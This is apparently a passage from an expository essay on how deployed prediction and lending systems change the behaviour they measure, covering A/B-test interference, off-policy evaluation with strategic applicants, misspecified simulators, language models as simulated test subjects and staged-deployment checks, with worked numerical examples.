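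When people leave because a system serves them badly, evidence of the bad service disappears from the records. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models users who are more likely to leave when predictions about them are less accurate. The learner then fits the remaining majority better, and even more of the minority leave. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) adds that well-served groups can also grow, for example when satisfied users invite their friends.

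Suppose 80 of every 100 users belong to a group with a 5% error rate and 20 to a group with a 10% error rate, and each month 5% of the first group and 10% of the second leave. After 20 months, the smaller group's share has fallen from 20% to about 8%. The average error has fallen from 6% to 5.4% only because the mix of users has changed.

Lenders have no repayment data on applicants they refuse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on accepted applicants can undermine the guarantee of reaching a stable model.

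### When test subjects share a market

Companies usually test a change with an *A/B test*, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares their results with everyone else's. This works if one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. *Markovian Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites a warning from eBay about testing a new search ranking. If the ranking leads test users to buy up certain items, fewer are left for other users.

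Suppose a charity has enough money for one loan at a time. Each week that the money is available, there is a 50% chance that somebody asks about it, and half of those people borrow. Each week that a loan is outstanding, there is a 50% chance that the borrower repays it. A simpler application form would raise the share of enquirers who borrow from 50% to 60%. The charity would make about 167 loans per 1,000 weeks with the old form and 188 with the new one, a gain of 21.

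To measure the gain, the charity tosses a coin each week to choose the form. The money is available in 64.5% of weeks, so the charity makes 194 loans per 1,000 weeks with the new form and 161 per 1,000 with the old one. The apparent gain is 32 loans per 1,000 weeks, which is about 55% too high because each extra loan from the new form ties up the money in later weeks, half of which use the old form.

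Farias and colleagues correct this with the *Differences-in-Q's* estimator, which compares long-run values instead of immediate results. Q is the long-run value that Q-learning also estimates. In this example, an extra loan adds one loan now but prevents about 0.35 later loans while the money is out. It therefore counts as 0.65, and 32 × 0.65 gives the correct gain of 21.

The Differences-in-Q's estimator is biased, but its bias shrinks with the square of the treatment's effect on the transition probabilities. Unbiased estimates can be far noisier. In a market with N rental units, their variance grows exponentially with N, while that of Differences-in-Q's grows only linearly. *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (2026) adapts the method to waiting lines. *Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator* (2025) extends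 it to systems whose dynamics change over time, and the tester doesn't need to observe the state.

A marketplace can also randomise both its customers and its listings. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (Chawla and Syrgkanis, 2026) compares customer-listing pairs in which both get the treatment with pairs in which neither does, and uses the mixed pairs to correct for interference. In their simplified market, this method underestimates the effect and the standard method overestimates it, so the two estimates give a range that should contain the true effect.

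Sometimes the data from a simple test are worthless. *Minimax-Optimal Static Estimators Under Interference* (2026) proves that, once interference passes a threshold, the static estimator with the smallest worst-case error returns zero whatever the outcomes are.

Learning algorithms being tested can also interfere with each other through shared training data, which *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls *symbiosis bias*. If a new lending algorithm lends to unusual applicants and the old one also trains on the results, both learn from those loans, but the test counts the losses only against the new one.

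### When a small trial gets a small response

Differences-in-Q's assumes that people react to the treatment they get, so it doesn't help if they react to the bank's overall policy. In the earlier lending example, when the bank approves a fraction θ of applicants, 50% + 40% × θ of applicants repay and the average loan earns 2θ − 1.5.

Suppose the bank currently refuses everyone and tests a policy of approving everyone by applying it to a random 1% of applicants. The overall approval rate is 1%, so hardly anyone has a reason to invest in their credit, and each loan in the trial loses 1.48. If the bank applied the policy to all applicants, each loan would earn 0.5. Running the trial for longer or in a bigger country doesn't help, because the overall approval rate stays at 1%.

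*Cluster randomisation* treats whole towns alike. If people judge their chances only by what happens in their own town, loans in the towns where the bank approves everyone earn the correct 0.5. But if 30% of their impression comes from towns where the bank refuses everyone, they act as if the approval rate were 70%, and each loan loses 0.1. (*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) cites a pricing study on Airbnb that used clusters to reduce interference.)

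Another option is to switch the policy for everyone from one period to the next. Suppose people's expectations move halfway to the current approval rate each month. If the bank alternates monthly between approving and refusing everyone, loans made in the approving months lose about 0.17 each. If it alternates every six months, they earn 0.18 each on average, and those made in the last month of each approving block earn 0.47. The design works only if the blocks are long compared with the time people take to respond.

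Randomised trials can also mislead when people compete for limited places. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) simulates a decision maker who can accept only 30% of applicants. A trial on a million simulated people accepted them at random, so they had no reason to be strategic. The rule learned from this trial did worse than the optimal rule once people competed under it. A gradient method that accounted for the competition found the optimal rule in all ten runs.

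### What old records can and cannot show

*Off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a new policy's value from an old policy's records, normally relies on the environment staying fixed. If the new policy would change the environment, the bank also has to know something about how it would change.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that earns 8 a day by walking to its task and 10 by running. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the rewards for both. Suppose each run lowers all later rewards by 1%. After 30 days of running, walking would earn only 5.92. If we extend this trend, we forecast that walking will earn 4.38 after another 30 days. But if the robot walks from then on, it keeps earning 5.92, because the decline came from running.

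Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, therefore estimates how the value of walking changes *when the robot walks*. It assumes that changes follow a fixed rule and that a policy's recent values are enough to predict its next one. The second assumption would fail for a bank if two populations were equally profitable today but would respond differently to the new policy. Chandak and colleagues also note that standard methods don't suit problems such as public health, because there is only one long history and nobody can restart it.

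Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, study applicants who change their features to qualify. The bank gives each refused applicant a few suggestions, and the applicant takes the one with the best balance of approval chance and effort. Suppose someone has a 20% chance of approval. A change that takes 2 units of effort would raise it to 60%, and one that takes 5 units would raise it to 90%. If α is how much the person minds a unit of effort, the three options are worth

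0.2, 0.6 − 2α and 0.9 − 5α

People with α below 0.1 make the bigger change, people between 0.1 and 0.2 make the smaller one, and everyone else does nothing. The bank can infer from these choices how hard people find it to change, and use that to predict what they would do under another policy. To do this, it has to record people's features before they adapt. It can't if it sees applicants only after publishing its rule, as in work by Munro that Vo and colleagues cite.

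The method also assumes that applicants consider only the suggested changes, and that applicants with the same features are equally likely to repay, regardless of how they came to have those features. The second assumption fails when people close credit lines just to look safer.

### How simulators go wrong

As in the tax example, several different assumptions about how people respond can fit the records from a single policy. Suppose the bank in the lending example approves 80% of applicants, and 82% of its borrowers repay. In one simulator, repayment correctly rises by 4 percentage points when the approval rate rises by 10. In another, it falls by 4 points because easy credit makes people careless. Both simulators fit the bank's records perfectly.

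With the correct simulator, the bank would approve everyone and raise its profit per applicant from 0.08 to 0.5. With the other, it would cut its approval rate to 42.5% and expect to earn 0.36 per applicant, but would actually lose 0.28.

Misjudging how quickly people respond can be just as costly. Suppose the bank now refuses everyone and is considering approving everyone. If expectations close half the gap each month, the bank recovers its early losses by the fourth month. If they close 5% of the gap each month, it loses money for 27 months and doesn't recover its losses until month 75. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the switch is worthwhile at the faster speed but not at the slower one.

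Regular recalibration may not reveal such errors. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that always sells out. Its sales records show that customers bought everything it stocked, but not whether they would have bought more. Detecting a hidden change requires trying something that the simulator doesn't recommend, which costs money if nothing has changed.

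Parikh and colleagues compare exploring continuously on all units with experimenting on a sample of them for a fixed period and within a budget. In their simulation of vending machines, experiments mostly did best when stocking mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many machines. When mistakes were cheap, no strategy beat the original simulator's policy by more than a few percent. The budget limits the loss predicted by the simulator, so it guarantees a limit on real losses only if the system hasn't changed. A bank that experimented on borrowers would also need a limit on the harm it observes.

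Simulating a policy under many assumptions is safer than trusting one set. *FairSense* (2025) varies the parameters of simulated lending, opioid risk scoring and policing to find out which of them drive long-term unfairness. In the lending case, profit maximisation reduced long-term unfairness more than equal opportunity did, as an earlier simulation study also found. But *FairSense* took its parameters from existing studies and used the same lending dataset as the earlier study, so their agreement is weak evidence about real borrowers.

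### Language models as test subjects

Simulating people with language models seems to avoid the need to specify by hand how they respond. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026), Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero checked this approach against 67 past marketing tests. For each test, they simulated 1,000 customers, each based on a real customer's profile, and had them choose whether to click.

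The simulated effects were much too large. They had the same sign as the measured effect in 70% of tests, but always predicting a positive effect would have been right 57% of the time, and repeating the real test would give the same sign only 69% of the time. The real results were too noisy to show whether the simulation had predicted anything.

Hut and Masoero then calibrated the simulation on the period before each test, when nobody had received the treatment and they knew how customers had behaved. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 77 in the 16 tests where they tried it. Calibration mainly corrected the size of the simulated effects, so a bank that is unsure of an effect's direction would need more than calibration.

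*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), a paper from Spotify, reports the opposite error, with raw model answers recovering only 39% of the human effect on data from the Upworthy Research Archive. Calibrating the answers against human results closed the gap. But this calibration carries over to a new treatment only if the relation between simulated and human answers stays the same, and checking that requires human answers to the new treatment.

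A simulation can also produce realistic answers and still give inaccurate estimates of treatment effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants in a climate psychology experiment across 62 countries. The language models predicted individual answers nearly as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in the treatment effects were about twice as large. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the effect estimates worse in 8 of 9 cases.

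The errors were larger for actions than for beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 among real participants, compared with 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. A tax authority that tested a campaign this way might wrongly conclude that changing what people say they believe would also change how much tax they pay. Li and Ji used three small models that are now well behind the best, so newer models may make smaller errors.

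Small changes in a simulation's set-up can also change its results. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.2 agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. The agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when a plain paragraph described their personality, and 23.0% when a bullet list described the same personality. The same change had a much smaller effect when the agents played against fixed strategies. With DeepSeek's model, changing the format shifted cooperation by at most 7.7 percentage points.

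*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that a treatment can also change what kind of person a model simulates, so groups of simulated users with identical descriptions are no longer comparable. For instance, the model might portray a customer who gets a discount as someone who was always thrifty. Adding the relevant details to the description in advance reduces the problem.

Some results are more encouraging. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), simulated effect sizes correlated at 0.915 with those from an experiment on 120 people. But *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) finds that simulated groups can match human cooperation overall without matching how individuals behave. Such a group might react quite differently from people when the rules change.

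*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses a more modest use of simulation, in which researchers use it to rank possible treatments and then test the most promising on people. This could let a bank run fewer trials on borrowers. But these validation studies mostly measure immediate reactions, such as clicks and survey answers, so they provide little evidence about how a population adapts to a lending rule over several years.

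### What to check during a staged deployment

A bank that introduces a rule in stages should measure how people respond as well as its own profit. Suppose it approves 10% of applicants in some towns and 20% in others. In the lending example, 54% of borrowers repay in the first group of towns and 58% in the second. This difference suggests that 90% would repay if the bank approved everyone, provided that the trend continues that far. The bank loses money in both groups, so if it measured only profit, it would have a reason to stop.

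To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the test needs about 2,400 loans in each group of towns, or more if neighbours tend to behave alike. About 2,100 of these borrowers would default. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the information is worth those defaults, and whether the bank should compensate the borrowers who default.

Each stage also has to last long enough for people to adapt. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, tested policy updates in a simplified form of poker. Of the updates that looked like improvements, 2.5% were harmful after the other players had adapted for one step, and 51.7% were harmful after eight steps.

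To save on expensive tests, Wang and colleagues also propose concentrating them on updates where the result could change the decision. In a driving simulation, the average loss from choosing the wrong update was 0.0055 with this method, compared with 0.0435 when the tests were spread evenly. The benefit was small in another poker game and unclear in a third set of games.

The measured speed of response sets a lower limit on the retraining interval. If half of the remaining response arrives each month, about 94% of the total has arrived after four months. If 5% of the remainder arrives each month, reaching the same share takes about four and a half years, and a recession could easily occur in that time. The bank can separate the response to its new rule from the effects of a recession by keeping some towns on the old rule. It has to choose these towns before full deployment because, as *Performative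 Learning Theory* (2026) notes, a system-wide model often leaves no control group. People in those towns may miss out on a better policy, so the comparison shouldn't run longer than necessary.

To find out who has stopped participating, the bank can compare each group's applications with the number of eligible adults in that group. Approval rates don't reveal who has stopped applying. In Eutopia, women disappeared from the applicant pool while approval rates stayed equal. If applications fall, the bank has to contact people who no longer apply.

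A bank needs to set stopping rules before it makes the first loan, with separate limits for financial losses and harm to people. The financial limit has to allow for how quickly people respond to the policy. In the example where expectations close 5% of the gap each month, a bank that stopped after losing 5 per monthly applicant would give up after four months on a policy that eventually pays.

A trial with no observed harm is weak evidence against rare but serious harm. If none of 1,000 people suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 people in a population of a million. This is a reason to expand the policy in several steps, pausing after each one long enough for delayed harm to appear. Stopping the policy doesn't repair harm already done, so the bank also needs a plan to restore people's credit records or refund them.

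Finally, the bank should write down what it is optimising, what feedback it trains on, and how it expects people to respond. In 2022 Gilbert and colleagues proposed *reward reports* for this purpose, which developers update whenever a system's objectives or assumptions change. For simulations, Ye and colleagues propose an audit card that records which design choices researchers varied and which results held up. In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), they argue that simulations used to choose policies need the strictest audits. If the bank records the expected direction and speed of the response before launch, its staff can compare them with the first towns' results before applying the rule to more people.
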